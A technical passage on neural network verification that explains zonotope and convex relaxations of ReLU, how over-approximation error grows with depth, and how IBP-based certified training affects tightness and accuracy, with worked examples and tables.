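In the zonotope, the verifier multiplies the neuron's entry in the centre and in every old generator by $\lambda$, then adds $\mu$ to the centre's entry. It also appends a generator whose only nonzero entry is $\mu$, in that neuron's coordinate, so a layer with 200 unstable neurons adds 200 generators.

Neurons that are almost stable need a much smaller correction than neurons whose input interval is centred on zero. The interval $[-0.1, 1.9]$ is as wide as $[-1,1]$, but $\mu$ is 0.0475 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

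### The triangle and the three areas

The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. A convex set contains the segment between any two of its points, so every convex enclosure of the graph contains this triangle. Its sides give three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l).$$

The first two inequalities come from the two pieces of ReLU, and the third is the upper side of the parallelogram. A verifier based on linear programming adds these inequalities for each unstable neuron, with $y$ as a new variable. The solver then finds the largest and smallest values of each quantity of interest.

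One can also add $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$ to a zonotope as constraints on its noise symbols, which gives a constrained zonotope. PyRAT also supports these. Adding up absolute values no longer gives the tightest bounds, so the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem for each bound. Lemesle and colleagues use the dual problem, in which every choice of nonnegative multipliers yields a valid bound, so the search can stop before the optimum and still give a sound result.

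DeepPoly is an alternative that needs less computation. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with one linear bound $y \ge \alpha x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha = \lambda$ gives the parallelogram. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari et al., 2022) builds on DeepPoly.

The rectangle from the box rule has area $u(u-l)$, the parallelogram $u|l|$ and the triangle $u|l|/2$, so the parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle. For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the areas are $2$, $1$ and $1/2$.

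| Enclosure of the graph | Outputs allowed for input $x$ | Area | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $0 \le y \le 1$ | 2 | $[0, 1]$ |
| Parallelogram | $x/2 \le y \le (x+1)/2$ | 1 | $[-0.5, 1]$ |
| Triangle | $\max(0,x) \le y \le (x+1)/2$ | 0.5 | $[0, 1]$ |
| The graph itself | $y = \max(0,x)$ | 0 | $[0, 1]$ |

The parallelogram has half the area of the box but gives a wider output range, because its lower side is at $-0.5$ when $x = -1$, a value ReLU never produces. Albarghouthi therefore calls the two approximations incomparable.

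A flatter parallelogram has a larger area and a narrower output range. For a slope $s$ between 0 and $\lambda$, the output range is $[sl, u]$, and $s = 0$ gives the box. The rule that Krukowski and colleagues chose by experiment amounts to the slope $\lambda^2$. On $[-1,1]$ this slope is 0.25, so the area is 1.5 and the output range is $[-0.25, 1]$.

A tight link between input and output can matter more than a tight output range. In an example from Athavale and colleagues, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[0,1]$ and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The true output range is $[0,2]$. Boxes give $[0,2] + [0,1] = [0,3]$. The first neuron is stable, and the minimal-area rule encloses the second in

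$$0.25 + 0.25\varepsilon_1 - 0.25\varepsilon_2 + 0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

The second neuron's own range is now $[-0.5,1]$, wider than its interval, but the bound for the sum improves to $[0, 2.5]$. Athavale and colleagues use 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both the constant and the coefficient of $\varepsilon_3$. This is sound, but it makes the new generator twice as large as necessary, and their output range of $[0,3]$ is no better than the one from boxes.

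A small enclosure can also lose its link to the input entirely. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) considers a program that sets $y$ to $x+1$ for positive $x$ and to $x-1$ for negative $x$. A parallelogram with new noise symbols for both of its directions can enclose the possible pairs $(x,y)$ in a smaller area, but its expression no longer includes the symbol for the input. The framework keeps the input symbols, which results in a larger set.

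### Two neurons with one input

Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Only $h_1$ is nonzero when $x$ is positive, and only $h_2$ is nonzero when $x$ is negative. The true hidden set therefore consists of the segments from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. It is not convex and has zero area.

Before ReLU, the two neurons hold $(x, -x)$, which traces the segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. The segment's bounding box is $[-1,1]^2$, and ReLU maps it onto $[0,1]^2$. The corner $(1,1)$ is spurious, because it would require $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at once.

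The zonotope starts with $x = \varepsilon_1$, so the values before ReLU are exactly $(\varepsilon_1, -\varepsilon_1)$. Both neurons are unstable, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.25$, and each receives its own new noise symbol:

$$h_1 = 0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.25 - 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_3.$$

This zonotope has centre $(0.25, 0.25)$ and generators $(0.5, -0.5)$, $(0.25, 0)$ and $(0, 0.25)$. It is a hexagon with corners $(1,0)$, $(1,-0.5)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$, $(-0.5,0.5)$, $(-0.5,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The symbol $\varepsilon_1$ cancels in the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which gives the exact range $[0,1]$ and excludes the spurious corner $(1,1)$. The hexagon still has a larger area than the box, 1.25 compared with 1, because it extends to negative values.

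The convex hull of the two segments is the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, whose area is 0.5. Like every convex set containing the two segments, it includes points that no input produces, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$. Intersecting the box with the hexagon gives exactly this triangle, since the box gives $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$ and the hexagon gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$. A verifier that keeps both the box and the hexagon is therefore as precise as the hull in this case.

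### Fixed face directions

General polytopes can have any number of faces in any direction. To limit computation, some verifiers fix the directions in advance and compute only how far out each face must lie. Zones are one class of polytopes with fixed directions. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) defines them by bounds on each variable and on the difference between any two variables. The extra bounds that Cheng and colleagues placed on neighbouring neurons have this form. The smallest zone containing a set uses the largest value that each variable and each difference takes on that set.

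Which directions help depends on the weights. For the two segments, $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $x$, so it ranges over $[-1,1]$. Every point of the unit square already satisfies this bound, so the best zone is the whole square and again contains $(1,1)$. The constraint $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$ would exclude that point, but zones do not allow constraints on sums. For the layer that copies $x$ into two neurons, the difference is always 0 and the zone is exact.

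Including every sum and difference of two neurons would cover both examples, but in a layer of 200 neurons this would take 79,600 bounds and could still miss relations between three or more neurons. Each bound may also require a separate optimisation. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on ACAS Xu, a set of small benchmark networks for preventing aircraft collisions. When the method passed polytopes from layer to layer, the average solver time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds at the first layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth, but the intervals at the sixth hidden layer were on average 61.9% narrower than with IBP.

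### Relaxing each neuron separately

The triangle is the smallest convex enclosure for one neuron with one input variable, but using a separate triangle for each neuron can lose relations between neurons. In the example with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the two triangles allow $x = 0$, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, although $h_1 - h_2$ must equal $x$. They still give the convex hull of the pairs $(h_1, h_2)$, so the loss here affects only the relation to the input.

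In other layers the hidden set itself also grows. Take the matrix from the two-step example of wrapping, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, and apply ReLU afterwards:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The values before ReLU fill a diamond. ReLU maps it onto the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the sum of the outputs, $h_1 + h_2$, never exceeds 2. Each neuron's input $v_i$ ranges over $[-2,2]$, and the relaxation bounds its output above by $h_i \le (v_i + 2)/2$. At $v = (1,1)$, which lies in the diamond, the relaxation allows both outputs to be 1.5, giving a sum of 3.

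| Set of $(h_1,h_2)$ | Area for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | Area for the diamond | Largest $h_1+h_2$ for the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hidden set | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Convex hull | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle for each neuron | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Box | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Zonotope | 1.25 | 7 | 3 |

For the diamond, the zonotope has by far the largest area, but it bounds the sum more tightly than the box does and as tightly as separate triangles do. The choice of shape therefore depends on which combinations of neurons the next layer computes.

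Researchers call the limit on such methods the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. One way past it is to relate a neuron's output to the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ individually instead of only to their weighted sum. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the tightest convex relaxation of this kind when the inputs range over a box. For the diamond, its upper inequalities are

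$$h_1 \le 1 + x_1, \quad h_1 \le 1 + x_2, \quad h_2 \le 1 + x_1, \quad h_2 \le 1 - x_2.$$

Adding $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \le 1 - x_2$ gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, the exact bound. The ordinary triangle contains only the average of the two inequalities for $h_1$, which is weaker. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and Anderson show that an algorithm can find in linear time one that a given point violates, so the solver can add them as needed.

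Another approach encloses several neurons of a layer jointly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes these multi-neuron relaxations as convex hulls in the combined space of the neurons' inputs and outputs. For the diamond, enclosing both neurons together gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ directly.

### Why exact hulls cost too much

A method called k-ReLU shows how the work grows with the size of the group. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains the computation for a group of $k$ neurons:

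1. Split the polytope of possible inputs into $2^k$ pieces, one for each combination of positive and negative signs. On each piece ReLU is linear.
2. List the vertices of every piece, including the neurons' outputs as coordinates.
3. Compute the convex hull of all these vertices.

Two neurons give 4 pieces, ten give 1,024, and a full layer of 200 unstable neurons can give about $10^{60}$. Verifiers therefore work with small groups of neurons, and the choice of groups affects the result. The original k-ReLU groups neurons whose triangles have similar areas. Mao and colleagues point out that k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons and in some cases is no tighter than the ordinary triangle relaxation. To study the best that joint treatment can achieve, they define a stronger relaxation that also includes stable neurons.

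Even without the splitting, listing vertices becomes infeasible in high dimensions, and a hidden layer of 200 neurons has 200 dimensions. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a zonotope with $n$ generators in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $n^{d-1}$ vertices. With 784 generators in general position, a zonotope has 1,568 vertices in two dimensions, about 614,000 in three and about 160 million in four.

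Writing the exact set as a hybrid zonotope avoids listing its pieces. Some noise symbols in a hybrid zonotope take only the values $-1$ and 1, and each combination of these binary symbols selects one piece. According to Lemesle and colleagues, a layer of $d$ ReLU neurons then adds only $4d$ continuous symbols, $d$ binary symbols and $3d$ constraints. The description stays short, but finding the largest output means searching over the binary symbols with a mixed-integer linear program, so PyRAT can use hybrid zonotopes only for small networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the exact description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. To shorten it, the method replaces exact ReLU graphs with a relaxation that has no binary symbols, and wherever it does so, the set again contains points that the network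 never produces.

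## How the error grows with depth

The spurious points that one layer adds become inputs to the next. Later layers can stretch this error, and they add more of their own when the incoming set is larger. In many networks, the error therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### A recursion for the error

The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two sets are. When one set contains the other, it is the largest distance from any point of the larger set to the nearest point of the smaller one. Let $R_i$ be the reachable set of layer $i$, $\hat R_i$ the over-approximation that the verifier computes, and $e_i$ the Hausdorff distance between them. A bound on $e_i$ needs two numbers for each layer:

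- $K_i$, the layer's Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two points.
- $\delta_i$ is the Hausdorff distance between $\hat R_i$ and $f_i(\hat R_{i-1})$, the exact image of the set that the verifier passed to the layer.

Every point of $\hat R_i$ lies within $\delta_i$ of some $f_i(s)$ with $s$ in $\hat R_{i-1}$. This $s$ lies within $e_{i-1}$ of some $t$ in $R_{i-1}$, so $f_i(s)$ lies within $K_i e_{i-1}$ of $f_i(t)$, which belongs to $R_i$. Adding the two distances gives

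$$e_i \le K_i\, e_{i-1} + \delta_i.$$

The input set is exact, so $e_0 = 0$, and applying the inequality layer by layer gives

$$e_L \le \sum_{i=1}^{L} \delta_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{L} K_j.$$

Errors from early layers add the most to the bound because they pass through more layers. In a ten-layer network where every $K_j$ is 2 and every $\delta_i$ is 0.1, the first layer contributes 51.2 to the bound and the last only 0.1.

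The bound would grow linearly with depth if no layer stretched distances and every $\delta_i$ were the same, but $\delta_i$ depends on the size of the incoming set. When a verifier encloses the image of a box under an affine map in a new box, doubling the width of the first box doubles the excess. With zonotopes, the output range of an unstable neuron with input range $[-r, r]$ starts at $-r/2$ instead of 0, so doubling $r$ also doubles this excess.

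Suppose a verifier rotates the square $[-1,1]^2$ by 45°, encloses the result in the smallest axis-aligned box, and repeats both steps. A rotation preserves distances, so $K_i = 1$. The first box adds an error of 1, and each box is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the one before, so the values of $\delta_i$ are $1, \sqrt 2, 2, 2\sqrt 2$ and so on. After ten steps the bound is about 75, compared with 10 if every $\delta_i$ were 1. The actual distance is about 44.

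More generally, suppose that $\delta_i$ is at most $\kappa_i$ times the half-width of the incoming set, measured in its widest coordinate. If the true set has half-width $r_{i-1}$, the computed set has half-width at most $r_{i-1} + e_{i-1}$, and the recursion becomes

$$e_i \le (K_i + \kappa_i)\, e_{i-1} + \kappa_i\, r_{i-1}.$$

The old error is now multiplied by $K_i + \kappa_i$ instead of $K_i$, so the bound can grow geometrically even if no layer stretches anything.

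The recursion covers the worst case, in which the error always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice, an error may shrink at the next layer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* uses this to select the faces of its polytopes. Some faces can be perpendicular to the directions that the next weight matrix stretches most, so that the polytope is tight in those directions.

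### A bound on the excess width

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, give a similar bound for IBP. They define the excess width as the width of the computed output box minus the width of the true output set, where width means the width in the widest coordinate. If the activation function has Lipschitz constant $\xi$, which is 1 for ReLU, and the input box has width $w$, then

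$$\text{excess width} \le \xi^L\, \|W_1\| \cdots \|W_L\|\; w.$$

With this definition of width, $\|W_i\|$ has to be the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. It cannot be the largest factor by which $W_i$ stretches a vector's Euclidean length, because that factor is 1 for a rotation. The bound would then never exceed the input width, even though repeatedly rotating a square and boxing the result can widen the box.

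The bound is sometimes close to the true excess. For the $2 \times 2$ matrix from the two-step example of wrapping, each row sum is 2. After ten steps from $[-1,1]^2$, the bound and the computed width are both 2,048 and the true width is 64, so the excess is 1,984. If every layer instead doubles its input, the bound is still 2,048, but IBP is exact, so the excess is zero. The bound can be this loose because the proof bounds the full width of the computed box, which is never smaller than the excess.

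Xiang and colleagues conclude that, for a given network, only a narrower input box makes the bound smaller, so they split the input. Their program first runs simulations and draws a box around the outputs. It then halves an input box only if its IBP output extends outside the box around the simulated outputs. For a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, this took 397 pieces and 0.14 seconds. An earlier method that used equal pieces needed 16,384 pieces and 4.4 seconds for the same output range.

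Splitting works less well with many inputs. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image just once would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. Also, once a piece is so small that no neuron is unstable, the network is affine on it, and further splitting reduces the absolute excess but not the ratio of the computed width to the true width.

### Tightness in linear networks

The ratio of these two widths is easiest to study in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare IBP with the smallest possible output box. If every input can vary by $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the half-widths of the two boxes are

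$$\text{smallest box: } |W_L \cdots W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1, \qquad \text{IBP: } |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. These are the expressions from interval arithmetic, with an equal half-width for every input. Mao and colleagues divide the first by the second, separately for each output neuron, and call the result the tightness $\tau$. It lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that IBP loses nothing. In the two-step example $\tau$ is $1/2$, and after ten steps it is $1/32$.

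For two layers, $\tau = 1$ holds for every input box exactly when no path through the network cancels another. The path from input $j$ to output $i$ through hidden neuron $k$ contributes the product $W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj}$, and for each pair of input and output, no two of these products can have opposite signs. Nonnegative weights are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if one layer maps $x$ to $x$ and $-x$ and the next subtracts the second from the first, both paths contribute $+1$ and IBP gives the exact range of $2x$. If the next layer adds them instead, the contributions cancel and the tightness is 0.

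This condition severely limits what a network can compute. Suppose that all weights are nonzero, and consider two inputs and two outputs. Four paths connect them through any one hidden neuron, and the product of the paths' contributions is positive because each weight appears in it twice. If IBP is exact, the four entries of $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ for these inputs and outputs have the same signs as the contributions, so their product is also positive, and any three of the signs determine the fourth. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 for $d = 10$. In an image classifier, if one class score rises with pixel A and falls with pixel B, every other score must also respond to the two pixels in opposite directions.

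For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues apply the linear formula locally. Near an input at which no neuron is exactly at zero, each ReLU stays on or off, so they delete the rows of the neurons that are off and apply the formula to the rest. For larger input regions this is only approximate. On a small MNIST network, the average relative error was at most about 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

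### What happens with random weights

Before training, the weights are random and most of the contributions cancel. Take two linear layers with $d$ hidden neurons between them and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. Each entry of $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ is then a sum of $d$ products with random signs, and its typical size grows with $\sqrt d$. IBP adds up the absolute values instead, and that sum grows with $d$. Mao and colleagues calculate the ratio of the expected widths as

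$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac d2\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For $d = 500$ the value is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide after only two layers. The variance of the weights does not appear in the formula, because scaling the weights changes both widths equally. An initialisation that keeps the IBP box at a constant size through the network therefore does not make it any tighter.

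For $L$ layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $d_{\min}$ neurons, the result is

$$\tau \le \tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ is $L/2$ rounded down. A seven-layer linear network with 200 neurons per hidden layer thus has a tightness of at most about 0.0007, which means that the IBP box is at least 1,400 times too wide.

With ReLU, the tightness given by the formula for two wide layers improves by a factor of about $\sqrt 2$, because roughly half of the hidden neurons are off and the effective width is therefore $d/2$. In an untrained seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues observed that tightness fell polynomially as they widened the network and exponentially as they deepened it, as predicted.

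The random orthogonal matrices of Krukowski and colleagues give almost the same rate. Boxing a cube again after each of $k$ such maps widens it by about

$$\left(\sqrt{2n/\pi}\right)^{k}.$$

The true set is still a rotated cube, so its hull is wider than the original cube by only one factor of $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. This factor is the reciprocal of $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$ when $n = d$, so in both calculations each layer after the first multiplies the error by about the same amount. With seven maps of 200 neurons, the IBP box would be about two million times too wide. This is much larger than the figure of 1,400 because the bound by Mao and colleagues counts only one factor for every two layers.

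Krukowski and colleagues state their theorem for orthogonal maps, but their proof requires the maps to be drawn at random. Some orthogonal maps cause no growth however many layers are chained, such as the identity and maps that only reorder neurons or flip their signs. An orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value widens a cube by a factor of $\sqrt n$, the most possible for an orthogonal map. These results describe typical random networks, and training can make the error grow faster or slower.

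### Growth in zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope's error comes only from unstable neurons, each of which adds a generator. The next layer multiplies this generator by the neuron's outgoing weights, so one neuron's error can affect every neuron in that layer.

One can write down the total effect. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes that the verifier uses for the ReLUs in layer $i$ (0 or 1 for stable neurons, between 0 and 1 for unstable ones), let $M_i = D_i W_i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the vector of the sizes of the new generators. The half-widths of the output are

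$$|M_L \cdots M_1|\, r_0 \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} |M_L \cdots M_{i+1}|\, \mu_i,$$

where $r_0$ contains the half-widths of the input box and the product for $i = L$ is the identity. The sum has the same structure as the error recursion, with $\mu_i$ in the role of $\delta_i$. Unlike in IBP, the absolute values come after the multiplication, so paths from the same noise symbol can still cancel. Errors from different neurons have different noise symbols and cannot cancel each other, even if the true errors are related.

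The sizes $\mu_i$ depend on the width of the input intervals, which already include the errors from earlier layers. A small network illustrates the feedback. Let one layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the next subtract the second from the first. The result is always $x$. For $x$ in $[-r, r]$, both neurons are unstable and the zonotope gives

$$x + \tfrac r4\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}} - \tfrac r4\,\varepsilon'_{\text{new}},$$

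with half-width $1.5r$. Repeating this block ten times multiplies the half-width by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, although the network still returns its input unchanged. If each block added only as much error as the first, the factor would be 6. IBP is exact here, since both paths through a block contribute with the same sign, and a verifier that also carries boxes would avoid the growth.

Wider intervals can also turn stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's true input range is $[0.2, 1]$, where ReLU changes nothing. If earlier errors have widened the computed range to $[-0.1, 1.3]$, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable and add a generator of size 0.046, an error it would not have added with the true range.

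Linear bounds show the same feedback. CROWN, a widely used method, works backwards from the output to the input, replacing each layer with linear upper and lower bounds. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), this preserves linear dependencies and gives much tighter results than IBP, but the quality of the linear bounds can depend on the interval computed for each neuron's input. α-CROWN extends the method by adjusting the slopes of the lower bounds with gradient descent. In the version that *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes, IBP supplies the first intervals and the algorithm then improves them layer by layer. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) recommends computing each interval by solving an optimisation problem as a possible way to obtain tighter bounds,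 because loose intervals from early layers considerably weaken the linear model of the whole network.

### Measurements from 2026

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured how the looseness of several methods' bounds changes with network depth. They trained networks to reproduce the function $\sin x + 0.3 \sin 3x + 0.05x$ and bounded the output for inputs that varied by 0.05 in either direction. The table gives the width of the computed output range divided by the width of the range found by sampling. The best possible value is again 1, and larger values mean looser bounds.

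| Layers | IBP | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The zonotope's excess rises from 8% to 44%, and CROWN's from 7% to 26%. α-CROWN stays almost exact at every depth, but with eight layers it took about 80 times as long as CROWN. Linear bounds therefore don't have to loosen with depth, at least in small networks with one input.

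IBP improves with depth here because each network computes the difference of two subnetworks whose weights are all nonnegative. IBP is exact for each subnetwork and loses precision only at the final subtraction, so the error cannot build up from layer to layer. Ordinary networks are not built this way, so the IBP column does not show how the error would grow in them.

Fingerhut and colleagues also found that the size of the input region affects the error. With eight layers, increasing the input radius by a factor of 100 made the zonotope's output range 12 times as wide relative to the radius. For their own method, the same ratio fell slightly, from 1.45 to 1.22. The increase for the zonotope is what one would expect if larger sets lead to larger approximation errors at each layer.

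The error grew much more when they applied a network repeatedly to its own output. They trained ordinary networks to predict the levels of two connected water tanks one step ahead, then passed the zonotope from each step to the next for up to 40 steps. With three layers, the ratio of computed to sampled size rose from 1.3 to 4.3 within 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size of the zonotope passed $10^6$ after 11 steps and reached $2.9 \cdot 10^{37}$ after 30, even though the sampled outputs shrank by a factor of more than 10,000. However, in 19 of the 60 eight-layer runs, the size never exceeded 10.

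The program also limited the number of generators after every step, which could have caused the growth. To test this, Fingerhut and colleagues raised the limit tenfold. The zonotopes became about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but the median step at which they first exceeded the sampled set by a factor of 100 did not change. The approximations at the activation functions therefore seem to be the main cause.

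### How training changes the growth

Neither ordinary nor adversarial training discourages cancellation. Adversarial training uses an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) to search the allowed region around each training image for a version that the network misclassifies, then trains on what it finds. IBP training instead propagates the whole region as a box and trains the network to classify even the worst corner of the output box correctly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that IBP is still central to all recent leading methods of certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

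Mao and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. A perturbation of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak additional penalty, and SABR propagates only a small box inside the allowed region. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

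| Training method | Accuracy at 2/255 | Tightness | Certified | Accuracy at 8/255 | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

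At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the PGD-trained network has a tightness of 0.001, which means its IBP box is about 1,000 times as wide as it needs to be. With IBP training, the box is only about 1.25 times as wide as it needs to be, but the network's accuracy is 18 percentage points lower.

IBP training has this effect because its loss depends on $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$, where contributions of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. Removing such pairs narrows the IBP box and need not change what the network computes. Mao and colleagues prove, under several technical assumptions, that for deep linear networks a small training step that reduces the additional loss from the box never lowers the tightness.

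The restriction on signs lowers accuracy. A network with a tightness close to 1 can hardly use one path to correct another, and classifiers often distinguish similar classes by subtracting one feature from another. The more strongly training favours tight boxes, the fewer functions the network can represent. In the table, the higher a method's tightness, the lower its accuracy.

High tightness is not necessary for robustness, however. At 2/255, IBP-R has a tightness of only 0.033 but the highest certified accuracy, because verifiers more precise than IBP can still prove its robustness. At 8/255, SABR and IBP have the highest certified accuracies. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box propagated in SABR training at 2/255, standard and certified accuracy both improved until the box had 40% of the full radius, where tightness was below 0.5. They found that tightness depends mainly on the size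 of the box propagated in training, and much less on the size of the perturbation the network must withstand.

### Depth and width under IBP training

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, then measured the share of training images for which IBP could prove robustness. This share rose up to 7 layers and then fell, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and so should fit the training data at least as well. Tightness dropped quickly up to 7 layers and then increased again.

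Their explanation is that the deepest networks start with extremely loose boxes, because tightness at initialisation falls exponentially with depth. Training then has to remove so much cancellation that the lost flexibility outweighs the benefit of the extra layers. The result is consistent with the popularity of seven-layer networks in certified training.

Widening the network worked better. As the width grew from half to 16 times the standard, the certified share of the training set rose steadily, with diminishing returns, and tightness fell only gradually. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised the certified accuracy of IBP training at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2%. Mao and colleagues state that width helped in every setting, but in their own results the certified accuracy of IBP training at 8/255 fell from 34.2% to 34.0%.

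Narrow layers can also widen the boxes. Suppose the data lie in a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, and a linear network compresses them to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs them. The network maps every data point to itself but widens boxes. On average, the smallest box containing the outputs is about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about $2k/\pi$ times as wide. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 8 and 64. A network that is at least as wide as its input can avoid this widening by passing every value on unchanged.

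### Training on the size of the output set

Training can also penalise the size of the output set directly, instead of using the worst corner. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) do this with zonotopes in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. Their loss is the usual classification loss at the centre of the output zonotope plus a weighted measure of the zonotope's size. Volume is hard to compute, so they measure size by the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. This measure is differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can reduce all the generators, including those from unstable neurons.

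Koller and colleagues designed the method for networks that fast verifiers can check without splitting the problem, and report that it performs competitively with other robust training methods. A small output set is not necessarily tight, because the penalty also shrinks the true output range. Too much weight on the penalty makes the network insensitive to its input.

Fingerhut and colleagues instead build the network so that bounding it requires no set propagation. Both of their subnetworks have nonnegative weights, so each output can only rise when an input rises. With $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$ for the subnetworks and an input box from $\underline x$ to $\overline x$, the output $\Phi_+ - \Phi_-$ lies between

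$$\Phi_+(\underline x) - \Phi_-(\overline x) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_+(\overline x) - \Phi_-(\underline x).$$

How tight this bound is depends on how the network divides a function between its two parts. For example, $1 - |x-1|$ has true range $[0,1]$ on $[0,2]$. Writing it as $x - 2\max(x-1, 0)$ gives $[-2,2]$, whereas $\min(x,1) - \max(x-1,0)$ gives $[-1,1]$. No other division gives a narrower range, because the width is at least the sum of all rises and falls, and this function rises by 1 and falls by 1.

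Penalizing this width during training leads the network towards a good division. For the sine function above, a small penalty reduced the ratio of computed to sampled width from 1.82 to 1.02 in three-layer networks, while the coefficient of determination $R^2$, for which 1 means a perfect fit, stayed at about 0.985. With the strongest penalty, $R^2$ fell to 0.939 for the sine function and 0.865 for the water tanks. Once the computed range matches the true one, a stronger penalty can reduce the width only by flattening the function itself. Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design only on regression tasks, so how much accuracy it would lose on image classification is unknown.

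## How the error depends on the number and place of the cuts

The user of a verifier can't change a trained network's depth but can choose where to cut the network. Suppose the verifier encloses the output of each stretch of layers between cuts in the smallest possible box and takes no other boxes. Adding a cut then either enlarges the output box or leaves it unchanged. How much the box grows depends heavily on the cut's location. In one twelve-layer example, five cuts leave the output box unchanged, while a single cut elsewhere doubles it.

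### One matrix for each block

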